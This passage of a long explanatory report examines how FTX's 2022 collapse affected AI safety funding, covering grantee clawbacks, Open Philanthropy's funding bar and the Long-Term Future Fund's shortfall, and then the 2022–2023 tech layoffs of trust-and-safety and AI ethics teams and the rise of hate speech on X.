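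The Center for AI Safety is the least clear case. In October 2023 FTX asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena seeking information about at least $6.5 million it had paid the centre, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety* reported that the payments ran from May to September 2022, and that the estate alleged the centre had not responded to requests for a voluntary account of them. A subpoena compels someone to hand over information rather than money, so this request came before any claim for repayment. Neither side seems to have announced an outcome. They may have settled privately, or the estate may have let the deadline pass.

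Other recipients also settled. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups, returned all its FTX money. In November 2023, ProPublica reached an agreement to return its grant voluntarily, as it had promised a year earlier. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation settled less than two weeks before the deadline. Its settlement and Evolve Bank's were to bring in about $21 million, including $12.8 million from the bank, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024).

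| Recipient | Received in 2022 | Position after the collapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | $1.25m | Mostly unspent, other funders willing | Returned, less costs |
| Effective Ventures | $26.8m | Donors agreed to help | Paid an equal sum |
| Lightcone | About $4m | Almost all spent | Paid $1.7m, plus legal fees |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5m | Not public | Inquiry, no announced outcome |

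ARC and Lightcone together gave up about $3 million, not counting legal fees. BERI's return of funds would add to that, as would the roughly $750,000 of the Effective Ventures money that was for the Long-Term Future Fund. Even so, the field probably lost several times as much in promised grants that never arrived.

### How much a grantee can safely spend

A hypothetical research group received $1 million from FTX in the spring of 2022. By November it had spent $600,000 and had no savings beyond the remaining $400,000. It didn't know whether the estate would demand the grant back. The table shows what it might have to pay. The third row uses Lightcone's terms, a settlement of 42.5% and legal fees of 15%, while the other rows leave out legal fees.

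| Outcome | Cost to the group | Left from the $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | $0 | $400,000 |
| Settlement for the unspent money | $400,000 | $0 |
| Settlement on Lightcone's terms | $575,000 | $175,000 short |
| Full repayment | $1,000,000 | $600,000 short |

The group can't safely spend any money. If the estate demanded full repayment, the group would already be $600,000 short, and any spending would add to the shortfall. With another $800,000 in savings, it would have $1.2 million and could safely spend $200,000, minus legal fees.

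Budgeting for the average outcome makes the group's position look better than it is. Suppose the group sees a 10% chance of having to repay the full $1 million. The expected cost is $100,000, which seems to leave $300,000 to spend. But the group will owe either nothing or $1 million, and if it owes $1 million, it will probably have to close.

A large funder could plan around the average loss, because it could spread the risk over many grantees. If ten such groups each faced an independent 10% chance of a $1 million claim, a guarantee for all of them would cost $1 million on average and free $4 million for research. The risks would not really be independent, though, because the same lawyers were deciding whom to pursue. Those lawyers would also learn from a guarantee that someone could pay. The FTX estate turned down $700,000 of Lightcone's own money and later got $1.7 million from Lightcone's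 backers, and the two may be connected.

The $400,000 would have paid four researchers $100,000 each for a year. If the group freezes the money in November 2022 and no claim is made by the deadline two years later, it still has the $400,000, but the researchers have probably found other jobs.

Other donors may hold back, because a gift to a group facing a large claim could end up with FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures said that new donations would not go towards its settlement, because it feared that a misunderstanding would disrupt fundraising at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Grantees could not easily exchange information, because their lawyers told them to say little and anything they wrote in public could help the other side.

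The lawsuit also delayed new work at Lightcone. Habryka had wanted to start a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, but being sued made Lightcone a bad place to host it. He had also set up a separate nonprofit for future projects, but by the time of the lawsuit it had done little beyond receiving a $50 deposit in its bank account.

Many recipients of small grants probably faced little risk of being sued. If a lawsuit costs $50,000, suing over a $20,000 grant loses money even if the estate wins. In its motion on the Effective Ventures settlement, the estate told the court that pursuing many of the smaller groups that Effective Ventures had passed money to would have been uneconomical, and that those groups might have had extra defences. The motion came about a year after the bankruptcy, probably too late to help many of them decide whether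 to keep spending.

### Whether recipients should return the money

ARC thought that its grant "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The customers had not agreed to pay for alignment research. Someone who is given a bicycle and learns that it was stolen should return it, even though they did nothing wrong. Keeping the money would also reward the theft if Bankman-Fried had taken it partly to fund such projects. A rule that let charities keep it might encourage founders of failing companies to rush their remaining money to favourite causes.

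The argument for returning a grant is harder to make once the charity has spent it, because someone else has to pay. Tallinn, whose money settled Lightcone's case, had done nothing wrong either, and that money could have paid for other work. But a charity that has spent a stolen donation has at least advanced its cause, as a commenter in the discussion of Lightcone's lawsuit pointed out, while the victims got nothing.

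ARC thought repayment was a harder question for organisations that had spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started. An organisation that would have done the work anyway saved its own money when FTX paid and can repay from those savings, but one that hired people only because of the grant has no such savings. The distinction seems right, though it is hard to apply because only the organisation knows what it would have done without the grant.

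Individuals have a better claim than charities to grant money they have already spent. A researcher who gave up another job and worked for six months on an FTX grant would have worked for nothing if they repaid it. A charity that spent its grant on its own mission made no comparable sacrifice. A reasonable rule is for individuals to keep the pay for work done before the fraud came to light and return the rest.

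Habryka considers the law itself unfair to nonprofits and would extend the protection for charitable gifts to donations from companies and foundations. The same commenter replied that this would not have helped after FTX, because the protection excludes intentional fraud. Setting a limit for companies would also be hard. Under the 15% rule, a grocery chain with $1 billion in sales and $20 million in profit could give away $150 million, and its suppliers would bear the loss if it failed.

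FTX's customers recovered more than most people expected. PYMNTS's *FTX Creditors Will Earn 119% Profit in Bankruptcy Settlement* reported that a court approved a plan in October 2024 to pay 98% of creditors about 119% of their claims. The "119% Profit" in the title is wrong, since 119% of a claim is 19% more than the claim.

ARC had said that it might keep its grant if customers got all their money back. But the repayment plan valued their cryptocurrency at its price at the time of the bankruptcy, so they missed most of the later rise. A customer with $10,000 of bitcoin would receive $11,900, even if the coins had since risen to $30,000. The wait also did harm, and one creditor quoted by Fortune in February 2025 wrote of "suicides, depression, divorces". The repayments weaken the case for pursuing a charity that has nothing left, but they give a grantee little reason to keep money it never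 spent.

One freelance researcher had received two grants totalling $33,000 and still had about $6,000 of the money when the deadline passed. She tried for months to return it, but the estate did not answer her emails. She decided that if the estate never replied, she would give the money to Feeding America, a network of food banks, partly because FTX had never shown much interest in American poverty.

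## How the remaining funders responded in 2022 and 2023

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, it paused most new grants in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community building. It called these areas "longtermist" because they aimed to protect humanity's long-run future. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, announced that the funding bar for all of them would rise and that he hoped to know by how much in about a month.

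During the pause, Open Philanthropy kept paying grants it had already promised and gave its core grantees what they needed to avoid serious disruption. It also kept making some urgent grants, especially small ones that seemed very likely to meet any new funding standard. Others could still apply, but it would not evaluate most of their applications until the pause ended.

Karnofsky gave three reasons for raising the bar. If FTX's grantees lost their funding, many would turn to Open Philanthropy, which would have more projects to choose from. Open Philanthropy's own capital had shrunk over the previous year, partly because shares in Meta, which Moskovitz co-founded, had fallen. The field and Open Philanthropy's spending on it were also growing. The bar would probably have risen even if FTX had survived, though less suddenly.

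Open Philanthropy later reported that its available assets lost about half their value during 2022 and had regained about half of that loss by early 2024. Meta shares caused much of the swing, although Karnofsky had said in November that they made up less of the portfolio than some people assumed. Moskovitz was gradually moving his money out of Meta, which left Open Philanthropy less exposed to any later fall in Meta's share price.

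Open Philanthropy's total giving still rose, from roughly $400 million in 2021 to more than $650 million in 2022 and more than $750 million in 2023, but the losses led it to scale back some plans. According to its review of 2022, it had tentatively planned to give $500 million that year to charities recommended by GiveWell, but gave $350 million. It changed those plans midway through the year because of the stock market, months before FTX failed.

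### How the shock reached groups that FTX had never paid

Suppose ten projects each cost $1 million. A steady funder has $5 million and a second funder has $3 million, so together they can pay for eight. Then the second funder fails, and the steady funder ranks all ten projects again.

| Project | Value in points | Funder before | Funder after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Second | Steady |
| B | 9 | Steady | Steady |
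| C | 8 | Second | Steady |
| D | 7 | Steady | Steady |
| E | 6 | Steady | Steady |
| F | 5 | Second | None |
| G | 4 | Steady | None |
| H | 3 | Steady | None |
| I | 2 | None | None |
| J | 1 | None | None |

Projects G and H lose their funding although the failed funder never gave them anything. Their own funder still has its $5 million, but it now funds A and C instead because they are better and need a new funder. The funding bar has risen from 3 points to 6.

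This makes sense for the steady funder. If it kept its old grantees, its $5 million would buy 29 points of value, but taking on A and C raises that to 40. The two funders together had been getting 52 points, so the failure removes 38% of the money but only 23% of the value. This is close to the best case because it assumes that the steady funder finds A and C quickly and judges them correctly, and that G and H close without leaving debts or scaring off anyone else.

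Growth in the field also raises the bar, even when the funder's budget stays the same. If the funder receives two new applications the following year, worth 9.5 and 7.5 points, it funds them instead of D and E, and the bar rises to 7.5.

In practice, grant decisions were not always all-or-nothing. Karnofsky warned that Open Philanthropy might give some projects smaller amounts than it used to. When its staff later ranked past grants, they sometimes split a grant into parts, because the first $1 million can do much more for a project than the next $1 million.

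### The new bar at Open Philanthropy

The pause ended around the turn of the year, after about seven weeks, but applicants heard about it only on 30 January, when Karnofsky (2023) described how Open Philanthropy had set its new bar for funding in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funds had made. For any two grants, they asked which one they would make if they could make only one. They divided the ranking into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to a given tier.

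They also needed a budget, so they assumed that longtermist work would get 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's money and estimated how much it could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% return after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year uses it up in 20 years, and spending 5.5% uses it up in 50. The policy they chose left room for spending to roughly double before it reached the 8% rate. That implies a starting rate of about 4%, which is less than the 5% return, so at that rate the money would never run out.

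The staff agreed to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and said it relied heavily on intuition. By value, about 40% of the past grants would have reached tier 4 and about 70% tier 5. His best estimate was that 55% would have qualified under the new rules, though he added that this did not make the other 45% bad grants.

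In a comment on the announcement, Haydn Belfield counted 142 longtermist grants from that period in Open Philanthropy's public database, worth about $235 million. If 45% of that money fell below the new bar, the excluded grants would total about $106 million. The number of grantees affected is much less clear, because ten grants made up more than half of the money. The largest, $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, was 17% of the total.

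Open Philanthropy apparently did not tell grantees their tiers. One commenter who helped start new charities wanted it to publish the whole list, so that founders could see what it would pay for and other funders could fill the gaps. Another replied that readers would treat a rating of one grant as a rating of the whole organisation. The heads of Rethink Priorities and Lightcone were willing to have their tiers published. Jonas Vollmer made the same offer for the Atlas Fellowship but withdrew it a few days later because he did not trust people to interpret the tiers correctly.

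Karnofsky expected to end support for more projects than usual, though generally with enough notice for them to plan. Benjamin Todd asked him whether the weakest grant that still got funding was now two or three times as valuable as before. Karnofsky had no good answer, because the ranking put grants in order without measuring how much more valuable one was than another.

### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

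The Long-Term Future Fund faced the same rise in demand with much smaller reserves. It received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues. As its cash ran low, it put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that cleared the bar it had set at the end of 2022. Of 100 grants from earlier in 2022, 28 would have fallen below that bar, and the fund would have paid only about 43 of the other 72 without delay. In July 2023 it had about $1 million in reserves, enough for a month's spending.

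On 29 August 2023, Long-Term Future Fund managers Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh appealed for donations to the fund and to a sister fund that supports effective altruism groups, in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). The Long-Term Future Fund wanted $6.2 million for the next six months, with $1 million a month for grants and $200,000 in total for running costs. Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million. That left $2.7 million for other donors to give, but the fund expected only about $700,000 from them without an appeal.

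Two weeks later the fund had raised about $1.1 million, including firm promises, or $3.3 million with the match. That covered 53% of the budget. The fund could now spend about $550,000 a month, $450,000 less than it wanted. Zhang no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months, but it still had good grants it could not afford.

The match added little to what Open Philanthropy usually gave the fund. It replaced fixed grants, which had supplied roughly $3 million in 2022, about 40% of the $7.4 million the fund received that year. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the fund $3.1 million. The two organisations wanted to become more independent of each other, and Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy, was about to step down as the fund's chair. One commenter wondered whether the match was a parting gift to a fund that no longer met Open Philanthropy's own standard for grants.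 Parikh thought the match was some evidence that Open Philanthropy still rated the fund's grants highly.

FTX caused only part of the shortage. The fund made either $10 million or $12 million in grants in 2022, depending on which of its accounts is used, but took in $7.4 million. It would have had to find more donors or cut back in 2023 even if the number of applications had stayed the same.

Parikh guessed that $100 in August was worth as much to the fund as $140 three months later. Tyler Maule, a commenter, pointed out that this amounted to an annual interest rate of 160%. Maule said that if money was that urgent, the fund could borrow against its expected December donations, or pay half of each stipend now and half later. Zhang replied that the fund might be able to borrow against firm promises, but could not rely on donations that nobody had yet promised. Such a fund may have to turn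 down a project in September that it could easily afford in January.

Applicants who missed out on funding were often early in their careers. In Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Daniel Eth described a typical borderline applicant in normal times as a recent graduate of a leading university who wants six to twelve months' pay to try some research. In 2023 such an application fell well below the fund's bar. Many stronger applicants had just finished SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and wanted to continue the research they had begun there. Habryka, one of the fund's managers, considered these applications better than usual and very urgent.

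Applicants also waited longer for an answer. By September 2023 the typical wait was about a month and the average was about two, while the fund still promised a decision within eight weeks on its website. Some decisions were delayed because the fund was holding applications until it had more money or trying to pass them to other funders. Ryan Carey, a commenter, thought the fund was failing at the basics. Habryka thought this was unfair, because the volume of grants had grown about fivefold in one to two years and other funders were still recovering from FTX's collapse. The published figures show a smaller rise in applications, to about 2.6 times the late-2021 level. Another commenter, who had fundraising experience, thought most foundations took longer than two months.

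Open Philanthropy could not simply take over these applications. The fund made about 250 small grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, while Open Philanthropy had only one person working mainly on technical AI safety. Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the fund's better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy.

Habryka considered paying researchers less to help the field cope better with the next funding shock. He had been using industry pay minus 30% as a rough guide for stipends. Lower stipends would stretch the money further, but some good researchers would leave for companies. He was undecided.

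### The rescue effort and the new funders

Some funders offered help within days of FTX's bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources* dates Nonlinear's emergency fund to 13 November. On 16 November, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited requests from people who had not received some or all of their promised FTX money, and from people who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Donors of $100,000 or more could contribute to the effort or ask Open Philanthropy to forward them particular kinds of applications.

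Open Philanthropy compared the projects affected by the loss of FTX's grants with everything else it could fund, as the steady funder does in the example above. It did not promise to replace the grants. It records $753,162 for individual FTX grantees who needed to change career plans, though some of the money may have gone to people outside AI safety. That is about 5% of the $14 million to $18 million in promised grants that AI safety probably lost. Open Philanthropy lists its grants to organisations separately, so it spent more than this on the whole rescue.

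It also took a lot of staff time. Ajeya Cotra (2023) recalled in *New roles on my team* moving into grantmaking that autumn and soon working full-time on "FTXFF bailout grants" until late January 2023. Cotra then ran Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme almost alone until a colleague joined in October, with no time to open a general call for applications or get to know academics who might move into the field.

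Jaan Tallinn increased his giving the most visibly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave roughly $18 million in 2022. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* reports that his donations funded $44 million of grants in 2023. He had pledged to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen, and ether's 2023 low of $1,190.03 reduced his commitment to $23.8 million, but he gave almost twice that amount.

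The Future of Life Institute joined Tallinn as a funder in the first of the two 2023 rounds, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). The second round came to $21.29 million, slightly above the top of the range the fund had expected. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme run by Lightcone, recommended $9.62 million of that.

Lightspeed was one of five grantmakers that started in 2023. The others were Manifund's regranting programme, an AI safety fund at the Foresight Institute, the Nonlinear Network and Meta Charity Funders. The Nonlinear Network does not seem to have published a budget, but the other four expected to give a total of between $8.5 million and $9.7 million that year. But $5 million of this was the original budget of Lightspeed, whose main backer was Tallinn. The rest came to less than $5 million, and not all of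 it was for AI. Demand far exceeded the money available. Lightspeed received about 600 applications and the Nonlinear Network about 500, though many people probably applied to both.

### Why money was short in 2023

By the summer of 2023 people were explaining the shortage in two ways. One was that FTX had taken a large part of the field's money with it. The other was that ChatGPT had brought in more researchers and projects than donors could keep up with. The grants of the four main philanthropic funders help to compare the two:

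| AI safety grants | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | At least $38m | $46m | $64m |
| FTX Future Fund | $32m | None | None |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $12m | $30m | $13m–27m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $7m | $4m | $4m |
| Total | At least $89m | $80m | $81m–95m |

The figures for 2022 are rough. Open Philanthropy's figure includes only its three largest AI grants that year: $14.5 million for alignment projects at various institutions, $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and $10.7 million to Redwood Research. The figures for the other two surviving funders are based on the assumption that two-thirds of their money went to AI, as is the higher 2024 figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FTX may never have paid some of its $32 million.

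Total funding for AI safety work fell by at least 10% in 2023. If Open Philanthropy made another $20 million in smaller AI grants in 2022, the fall was about 27%, close to the 30% in one forecast from July 2023. The increase in Tallinn's giving made up for more than half of what FTX had given.

Open Philanthropy estimated that the catastrophic-risk projects above its funding bar had grown by around 50% a year for the past few years, though growth might have been slowing. To keep pace, the four funders' $89 million would have had to rise to about $134 million in 2023, which is $54 million more than they gave. FTX was the donor most likely to provide the extra money before it collapsed. If it had carried on at its early 2022 pace, it would have given another $60 million to $80 million, enough to close the gap. At the lower estimate of $15 million to $20 million, it would have closed only about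 a third of the gap.

ChatGPT probably explains less of the growth in applications than people assumed. It came out on 30 November 2022, but the Long-Term Future Fund's monthly applications had already nearly doubled between late 2021 and 2022, and FTX was making grants for most of 2022. Monthly applications rose another 30% in early 2023, and some of those applicants were probably former FTX grantees looking for a new funder. ChatGPT may have had a larger effect later in 2023, or on people who applied elsewhere.

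Part of the problem was a lack of people to assess grants. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million to technical AI safety in 2022 and a similar amount in the first nine and a half months of 2023. With more staff, that amount could "pretty readily double or more". Open Philanthropy's total giving for catastrophic risks had not grown much in 2023, because it was mainly hiring people to make more grants later.

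Total funding probably passed its 2022 level in 2024. Government, company and smaller philanthropic grants bring the 2024 total to at least $111 million, though Open Philanthropy's smaller grants could have brought the 2022 total close to that. Funding was clearly above its 2022 level in 2025, when Open Philanthropy alone gave about $409 million. Its technical AI safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to an expected $130 million or more in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy (2025). The shortage therefore lasted one to two years after the collapse.

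### Whether funders should have spent more

In comments on the November announcement, some people argued that Open Philanthropy should spend more while other funders were spending less. One pointed out that the money had gone but the researchers, the ideas and the people who could judge them were still there, so each remaining dollar should buy more than usual. FTX's staff had already vetted the projects, so Open Philanthropy could ask them which grants they were most enthusiastic about and start with those.

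The same commenter thought that a funder who expects its bar to fall later should lower it now. Suppose the bar is 6 points this year and the funder expects it to be 4 next year. The funder will turn down a project worth 5 now and accept one worth 4 next year. It would gain a point by spending that money on the first project instead. The commenter added that a large unexpected loss should still raise the bar somewhat, because there is less money in total over the years.

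Others did not think that a grant from FTX proved a project was worth saving. FTX had given money away quickly, and some of the projects it funded might never find another funder, particularly in a weak economy. Funding them for another year or more could just delay their closure. One commenter suggested that if the bottom 20% of projects were not worth funding, Open Philanthropy should let them end, with perhaps three months' money to help people move on. The commenter accepted that letting projects fail might discourage people from starting new ones, but worried that funding weak work would do more harm.

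People also disagreed about how long Open Philanthropy should make its money last. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked why it was planning over 20 to 50 years when many people expected AI to transform the world much sooner. Karnofsky replied that it might need the money most when such AI was close and it was clearer what to do. He added that even a 10% to 25% chance of a longer wait was some reason to hold money back. He said he would spend faster if there were enough strong projects below the current bar, but after looking at the ranking, he did not think there were.

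With hindsight, the case for spending more looks stronger, since Open Philanthropy's assets partly recovered and its AI safety grants grew several times over. Karnofsky could not have known in January 2023 that this would happen. Open Philanthropy also had so few people to assess technical projects that it would probably have struggled to spend much more on them effectively.

The Long-Term Future Fund offered a way around that problem. By September 2023, its managers had already judged many more projects worth funding than it could afford, and it was $2.9 million short of its six-month budget. Open Philanthropy could have covered the shortfall with less than 0.4% of what it gave that year.

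## The 2022–2023 technology layoffs and the teams that reviewed products for harm

While Open Philanthropy was ranking its old grants, technology companies were laying off thousands of staff. They had hired heavily during the pandemic, when work, shopping and entertainment moved online and borrowing cost almost nothing. Meta grew from about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 to about 87,000 in September 2022. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, later said he had expected the surge in online activity to last and had been wrong.

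The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 4% by the end of the year. Higher rates make distant profits worth less today, so investors pressed companies to earn more now. Advertisers also became cautious, and Meta's yearly revenue fell in 2022 for the first time.

The tracking site Layoffs.fyi counted nearly 160,000 technology job cuts in 2022 and more than 101,000 in the first six weeks of 2023, according to Competition Policy International's *US Tech Layoffs Shrink ‘Trust & Safety’ Teams Endangering Compliance*. In those two years Amazon announced 27,000 cuts, Meta 21,000, Google's parent Alphabet 12,000 and Microsoft 10,000.

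Some of these people worked on trust and safety or responsible-AI teams. Many companies had built such teams only after the 2016 US presidential election, when their platforms came under more scrutiny (Duffy, *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, CNN, 2023). These teams bring in little revenue and the harm they prevent is difficult to count, so they are hard to defend when a manager has to cut costs.

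### Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter, later renamed X, on 27 October 2022 for $44 billion. The purchase left the company with about $13 billion of debt, and Musk said it was losing more than $4 million a day. In April 2023 he told the BBC that its staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to find out how many of the people who left had worked on safety. The table gives the main figures from eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), with Musk's figures for the whole company in the last row.

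| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety, employees and contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators, employees | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators, contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Whole company, employees | Just under 8,000 | About 1,500 | About −80% |

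The layoffs affected engineers about as badly as the rest of the company, and affected moderators less, especially contractors. Moderators decide what to do about individual posts, while engineers build and repair the tools that find those posts and route them to the right person. A platform that loses most of its engineers can keep running for a while on the tools they built.

X supplied these figures, some of them after the deadline, and eSafety found that it had not complied with the legal notice. It is also unclear how much the categories overlap. X listed 111 trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region but more than 2,000 content moderators there, so the trust and safety total can't include all the moderators. If the two groups don't overlap at all, Twitter had about 6,800 people in them before the purchase and lost 23% of them, rather than 30%.

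In November 2022 Twitter laid off about half its staff but only 15% of its trust and safety department, a figure that AlterNet's *Fact-checking on social media becoming a thing of the past* cites from CNBC. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reports that more people then resigned and that the company made further cuts in January 2023.

The AI ethics team fared worse, reportedly shrinking from 17 people to one in the first round of layoffs. The team studied Twitter's own algorithms and published its findings. In 2021, for example, it showed that the tool that cropped photographs for previews favoured white faces over Black ones and women's faces over men's. Twitter had a commercial reason to keep moderators, because advertisers don't want their adverts next to abuse, but few advertisers would have noticed that the ethics team was gone.

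### Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to 80 Level's *Microsoft has reportedly laid off the entire ethical AI team*. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, and most of the others moved elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice-president, told the remaining members that the team was "evolving" rather than disappearing. Redmond Channel Partner's *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (2023) reported that those members learned on a video call on 6 March 2023 that they were losing their jobs, as part of the 10,000 cuts Microsoft had announced in January. The layoffs therefore explain at most a quarter of the team's decline since 2020.

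*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023) cites current and former employees who said that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team to connect its AI principles closely to product design. Microsoft replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and that its product teams now had people who were "accountable for ensuring we put our A.I. principles into practice" (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*). In May 2023 the company said nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time.

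Microsoft's reply is a good answer to the charge that it had abandoned the work, since seven people were few compared with 129, but a weaker answer to the employees' complaint. Someone on a product team reports to a manager who wants to release the product, while someone on a central team can object without arguing with their own boss. The number of people working on responsible AI doesn't show how often they persuaded anyone to change or delay a product.

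In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products. Over the following months it ended contracts with about 200 content moderators and laid off at least 16 people who worked on well-being at Instagram and more than 100 in jobs related to trust, integrity and responsibility, according to a CNBC report that AlterNet summarised. Meta also cut most of a team of about 50 that worked on misinformation, according to *Most Of Meta's Anti-Misinformation Team Laid Off Amid Oversight Board Call Out* in International Business Times. A spokesperson said that the remaining members were joining other trust and safety teams that did similar work, and that Meta was still investing in protecting its users.

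Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023; the team had already shrunk in a reorganisation earlier that year. The company moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products and the others to AI infrastructure, and said they would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta. By then Meta's revenue was growing by more than 20% a year, so it was no longer short of money.

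Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink trust and safety teams* (2023) noted that Alphabet cut staff in early 2023 at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for content moderation. Jigsaw lost about a third of its people. Amazon's cuts reached Twitch, its live-streaming service, which laid off about 400 people in March 2023. The Financial Times, citing one person familiar with the decision, reported that these included Twitch's ethical AI team, and that Twitch had made the teams working on AI products responsible for avoiding bias.

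| Team | Size before | What the company did | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, AI ethics | 17 | Cut all but one | No known successor |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | About 30, then 7 | Moved most, laid off the last 7 | Product teams, Office of Responsible AI |
| Meta, misinformation | About 50 | Cut most | Other trust and safety teams |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Not public | Split it up | Mainly generative AI products |
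| Google, Jigsaw | Not public | Cut about a third | Remaining Jigsaw staff |
| Twitch, AI ethics | Not public | Reportedly cut the team | Product teams |

Companies usually said that they had moved the work to product teams. This can be an improvement if those teams take the job seriously, because a reviewer who joins a project early can change its design, while a central team may see it only when it is nearly finished. But a company that wanted to stop paying for the work would say the same thing. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how many product staff had time set aside for such reviews and what happened when they objected.

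### Whether companies cut safety staff more than others

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft appear to have singled out safety staff in their layoffs. Alphabet laid off about 6% of its workforce but a third of Jigsaw. Meta laid off about 24% over two rounds but most of its misinformation team. Microsoft laid off less than 5% but eliminated its ethics and society team.

However, reporters write about teams that are closed far more often than teams that survive. Suppose a company has 20 teams of equal size, two of which do safety work, and it cuts 10% of its staff by closing two teams at random. It has about a 19% chance of closing at least one safety team. If many companies did this, about one in five would produce a headline about an abandoned safety team, even though none of them had targeted safety work.

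The result also depends on which staff one counts. In 2021 Meta said it had about 40,000 people working on safety and security, including contractors. The cuts reported above, from the 200 moderators to the misinformation team, add up to fewer than 400 people, less than 1% of that number. The true total was probably higher, because the press won't have found every case. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* states that Meta's layoffs had an "outsized effect" on trust and safety work. This could be true even if Meta cut those staff no more heavily than other staff, because a team may depend on a few engineers who maintain its tools.

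Only Twitter's figures allow a proper comparison between cuts to safety staff and cuts to other staff, and they don't show that it cut safety staff by a larger share. It cut its trust and safety engineers by about the same share as everyone else, and its moderators by a smaller one. Its AI ethics team lost 94% of its members, but the team was so small that keeping three people instead of one would have made its percentage loss about the same as the company's.

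For the other companies, one would need headcounts for each kind of job on the same dates before and after the layoffs, with employees and contractors counted separately. One would also need to know who moved to another team and whether they still did safety work there. Layoff notices that companies file with US states often list job titles, but they leave out transfers, most contractors and the people who stayed. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each EU language, but the first reports came out in late 2023, too late to give a figure from before the cuts.

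Small teams studying the ethics of AI seem to have done worse than frontline moderators. The teams at Twitter, Microsoft and Twitch lost all or nearly all of their members, while Twitter kept 88% of its contract moderators. This conclusion is tentative because some companies may have kept their ethics teams intact without attracting attention.

### What happened to hate speech on X

Twitter's response times are the closest thing to a direct measure of the work its missing staff had done. According to eSafety, the median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for public posts and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. The delay for direct messages matters more because Twitter had no automated tool to detect hate in them and relied entirely on user reports.

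Having fewer staff probably caused some of the delay, but the workload also grew. According to data X gave eSafety, Twitter received about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the purchase and 830,000 in the seven months after it, so average daily reports rose by about 23%. The share that Twitter accepted as breaches of its rules hardly changed, going from 0.86% to 0.75%.

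*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) measured hate speech on the platform. The team listed 49 hateful words, collected posts containing them from five random five-minute periods each day in 2022, and used Perspective, an automated classifier built by Jigsaw, to remove posts that were probably not hostile. Hateful posts rose sharply after Musk took over, while posts containing the ordinary word "thing" stayed fairly steady. The team also followed 195 users who had posted hate speech that October or November, and the share of hateful words in their posts roughly quadrupled immediately after the purchase.

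A second study, *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), extended the data to June 2023, because two months are not long enough to distinguish a lasting change from a burst of people testing the new owner. It found about 50% more hateful posts a week than before the purchase, compared with 8% more posts overall. The largest weekly spike came in April 2023, during a boycott of Bud Light beer over an advertisement with a transgender influencer, but without that week the increase was still 44%. Posts with a transphobic slur rose the most, from about 115 a week to 418. The researchers checked 100 posts from their filtered sample by hand and judged 91 to be clearly harmful.

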